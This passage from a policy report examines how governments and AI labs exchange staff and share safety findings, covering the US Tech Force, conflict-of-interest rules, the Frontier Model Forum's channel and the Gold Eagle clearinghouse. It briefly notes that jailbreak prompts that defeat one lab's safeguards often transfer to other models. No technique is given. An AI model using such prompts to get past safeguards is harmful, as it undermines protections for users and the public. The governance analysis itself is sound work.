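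| Congressional technology fellowship | Usually a charity or scientific society | About a year | Whatever the office or committee shares | Leaves or finds a job in government |
| UK AISI recruitment | The British government | Ordinary employment | Models and results that labs share, subject to vetting | Can stay |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments and some other organisations, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2024). Companies do not qualify, so a lab cannot lend an engineer this way. A university researcher could use the scheme, as could a METR evaluator if an agency accepted METR as an eligible non-profit. People who join an agency remain employees of their home organisation but may have to follow federal ethics rules, according to FEDweek's *Federal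 Manager's Daily Report*.

Nobody knows how many people use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act's mobility program. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Personnel Mobility Program* that the agencies it reviewed used the program infrequently, though they considered it fairly cheap and easy to run. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lacked complete figures and declined to collect more because it considered new reporting requirements burdensome, according to Federal Times' *Why aren’t more agencies using the personnel mobility program?* There is also little evidence about the program's results. GAO's earlier review, *External Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act’s Mobility Program* (2001), found that the National Science Foundation, a heavy user, paid most of the costs and did not routinely measure what the postings achieved.

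Congressional fellowship programmes are small. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The offices get free expertise, but the donors who fund a fellowship may have views on the laws the fellow works on. In 2023 critics objected that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, was paying for AI fellows in Congress. Fellows can help legislators ask labs better questions, but they do not usually test models.

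UK AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Recruits like these can train colleagues for years, whereas someone on a one-year fellowship may leave soon after learning the job. But the recruits' knowledge of their old lab's methods goes out of date. The institute's headcount does not show how many of its staff came from labs or how long they stayed.

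### The Tech Force's slow start

The Tech Force is the largest of these schemes. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring 1,000 technologists into government for stints of up to two years. OPM lists OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the programme's partners. Partner companies help train recruits and can lend managers, who take leave from their jobs.

OPM's director had hoped to hire the first 1,000 people for Tech Force as early as the end of March. By May the programme had made up to 200 hires, but only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

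The programme uses a hiring authority that skips the usual ranking of applicants, so the law was not the main cause of the delay. OPM recruits and screens candidates, but each agency must hire, pay and onboard its own recruits. Agencies were not used to hiring from a shared list, and some personnel staff were confused about which rules applied. An Energy Department official also complained that onboarding is slow.

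The earlier Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had the same division of labour, had similar trouble. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that about half of the programme's finalists did not get a federal job in the decade before it closed in 2025. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have deterred some. In the US Digital Corps, one agency formally hired all the fellows and lent them to the others, but the 2024 cohort had only 70 fellows, so it does not show that central hiring would work for 1,000.

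The Tech Force may do little for AI safety even if it reaches its target. LawAI notes that the programme's listed projects focus on modernising government computer systems and do not mention evaluating advanced models. However, Executive Order 14409 directed OPM to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the programme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Some of these specialists could help agencies assess a model's hacking abilities.

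Most recruits are in their first year, so it is too early to measure retention. The Digital Corps aimed to move fellows into permanent jobs, but the Tech Force does not necessarily expect recruits to stay. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

### When people work for both sides

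An engineer on leave from a lab may be the best person to test its model, but may also have the most to lose from a bad result. Suppose the engineer is due $2 million of the lab's shares over the next few years. If an alarming finding lowered the share price by 5%, the engineer would lose $100,000, or half a year's pay at the top of the Tech Force scale.

Federal law generally bars companies from paying officials for their government work. The Justice Department (2026) advised that Tech Force members can still collect shares their company had already awarded them. Its advice assumed that they would take no part in any matter affecting that company. OPM said that making recruits give up such pay "would be unworkable" because nearly everyone it wanted to recruit from industry had some. A member of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington said the arrangement "raises a lot of very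 serious concerns", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

Recusal has two weaknesses in AI testing. Someone who owns Google shares and stays out of Google's tests still has a conflict of interest, because they may gain if a test makes OpenAI look unsafe. Recusal also excludes the people who know a lab best. If a team of eight has two members from each of four labs, any test of one of those labs' models is left to the six who have not worked there. The other two could still teach them general techniques beforehand.

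Officials who hope to join a lab may avoid offending it. A tester whose pay could rise fivefold at a lab, for example, has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Paul Christiano, the institute's former head of AI safety, is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Neither move is evidence that they had favoured those companies.

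American law lets most officials take a job at an AI lab as soon as they leave government. It permanently bars them from representing the lab to the government on specific cases they worked on, and senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Senior British officials need approval for many outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and the government can ask them to wait before starting.

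Long waits before officials can join a lab would make it harder for governments to recruit. An official earning $200,000 a year who is offered $1 million a year by a lab would lose $500,000 by waiting six months, or $400,000 if the government kept paying their salary. A narrower rule could let former officials start work but bar them for a year from the lab's dealings with their old agency. Publishing each person's former employer, shareholdings and recusals would be less restrictive still, though some specialists might object to the loss of privacy or fear attention from foreign spies.

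### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Labs also need a way to share findings when no staff are on exchange. A prompt that defeats one lab's safeguards often works on other labs' models, so a warning can help several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, set up a channel for sharing findings in March 2025. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

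Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or preparing for incidents, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

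These limits are partly a response to antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Suppose one lab tells another that its next model, due in March, can write working attacks on bank software. The warning about the ability could improve both labs' safeguards, but the date could help them coordinate their launches. The lab can leave out the date, but disclosing the ability still reveals something about its progress, and a researcher who has read about it cannot forget it when planning a new product.

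In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement applies more clearly to stolen passwords than to findings about a model's ability to help with biology. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

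Agreements to slow development carry more legal risk than shared warnings, because they can directly limit what customers get. In September 2026 plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Labs do not seem to need a broad exemption to share a dangerous prompt. Written guidance with examples would reassure cautious lawyers without protecting a deal to delay products.

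Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards), security flaws and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published how many findings members shared or how quickly they acted on them. It also has not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what happens to a member that shares nothing.

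Outside auditors and governments cannot read the channel. The Forum planned to include other AI companies first and to explore sharing with governments. It also warns that members will share less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. That is plausible, but excluding governments means five competitors could know about a near miss that no regulator has heard of. One solution would be for labs to give CAISI the technical details under a promise that they won't be used for enforcement, much as NASA handles pilots' reports. Labs would still have to make any reports the law already requires.

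### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for the growing number of software flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Defense Department. It had begun taking reports by July, according to the White House (2026), and AI labs, open-source software groups and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

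Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to schedule operations. The lab reports it, and Gold Eagle's staff check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it, and assess how urgent it is. They alert the program's maker through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The maker writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps get it to hospitals.

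Ranking the flaws may be the most useful step. If a model finds 3,000 flaws, 150 of them dangerous, and software makers can fix 100 a week, fixing them all takes 30 weeks, but makers who start with the dangerous ones finish those in a week and a half. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations set such priorities.

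| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Six member companies | Labs, software groups, infrastructure operators and agencies |
| Who can read | The same six companies | Makers of affected software, agencies and operators that need to act |
| What it covers | Weaknesses in AI models, threats to them and their dangerous abilities | Flaws in software, mainly those that AI finds |
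| What participants have shared | Jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, with no published total | Flaws from several industries, with no total given at launch |

Gold Eagle can warn a hospital about a security flaw in its software, but it isn't meant to report which model found the flaw or how easily someone could misuse that model. An auditor studying models' dangerous abilities would therefore learn little from it.

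A company also takes some risk by contributing. A list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to hackers, and the Defense Department, which helps run the clearinghouse, includes an agency that uses such flaws to spy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share cyber threat information. But the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the act would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Without it, contributors might have to rely on contracts with the government for protection.

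### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed drawing assessors for the classified cyber tests from federally funded research and development centres, which are independently run organisations that do long-term research for government agencies. It suggested MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon. Agencies would still make the final decision on each model.

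The centres are more independent of labs than private auditors are, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They also have experience in cybersecurity. But they depend on the agencies whose tests they would judge. If criticising a benchmark made an agency 2 percentage points less likely to renew a $50 million contract, the criticism would cost the centre an expected $1 million. Carnegie Mellon's institute already operates the platform that Gold Eagle uses, so it has a working relationship to protect.

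The proposal suits the cyber benchmark better than tests for deception, because the leading specialists in deception testing mostly work at labs, UK AISI and small non-profits. The government could test the proposal cheaply by having two centres separately assess a retired benchmark that contained some deliberate mistakes, then recording how many each centre caught and how long it took. A multi-year contract that an agency could not cancel over an unwelcome finding would make the centres more independent.

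### An illustrative programme for 20 people a year

An illustrative exchange programme, with invented targets, would place 20 people a year for 18 months each, so that training did not take up most of a posting.

| People a year | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | AI labs | CAISSI |
| 4 | Universities and non-profit auditors | CAISSI |
| 4 | CAISSI, CISA and other agencies | Labs and outside auditors |
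| 6 | Universities and testing institutes in allied countries | Outside auditors in the United States |

**Funding.** Once the programme was fully running, 30 people would be in post at any time. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so these posts would cost $10.5 million a year. Three programme staff would cost another $1.05 million, and paying the six lab employees for a three-month wait before they returned would add $300,000, for a total of about $12 million. This is more than CAISSI's annual appropriation, so Congress would have to fund it separately. Labs would pay nothing. The same money would employ about 34 permanent specialists, so the programme is worth funding only if its participants know things that permanent recruits do not, or take useful knowledge back with them.

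Every host would sign a standard agreement before recruitment began. It would set out which systems and records a participant could use, the security rules, and who would own any invention. Security checks would start on the day of selection, and participants would do unclassified work until the checks were complete.

The 14 people moving between American organisations and agencies would be US citizens, because most would need federal appointments or clearances. The six foreign specialists would work at auditors, which would arrange visas and multi-year export licences before choosing a model to test.

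Participants could not assess any lab they had worked for or owned shares in. While they still held shares in a lab, they also could not assess its direct competitors. Lab employees would therefore spend most of their time building tests and training colleagues. For a year after returning to their lab, they could not handle its dealings with CAISSI. The programme would publish each participant's previous employer and recusals.

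Participants could publish their methods and unclassified findings after a 30-day review. The host could remove trade secrets, personal data and details that would help attackers, but would have to list and explain each removal. A reviewer employed by neither side would settle disputes within ten days. For classified work, officials would have to produce an unclassified summary within 60 days.

The programme would aim to fill at least 18 of the 20 places and have half of the participants start within 60 days of selection. It would publish how many findings reached someone who could still change a release, and where each participant worked two years later. The main measure would be whether the host's staff could run a new test after the participant had left, since a test that only the visitor can run has not been passed on to the host.

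To test whether the postings help, hosts could propose 40 suitable projects a year and the programme could choose 20 at random to receive a participant. Suppose that 12 of the 20 projects with a participant produced a test that others could repeat, compared with six of the 20 without a participant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time, so one year's results would be inconclusive. The same success rates over three years would be much stronger evidence, because chance would produce such a gap well under 1% of the time. Those three years of postings would take three and a half years to complete.
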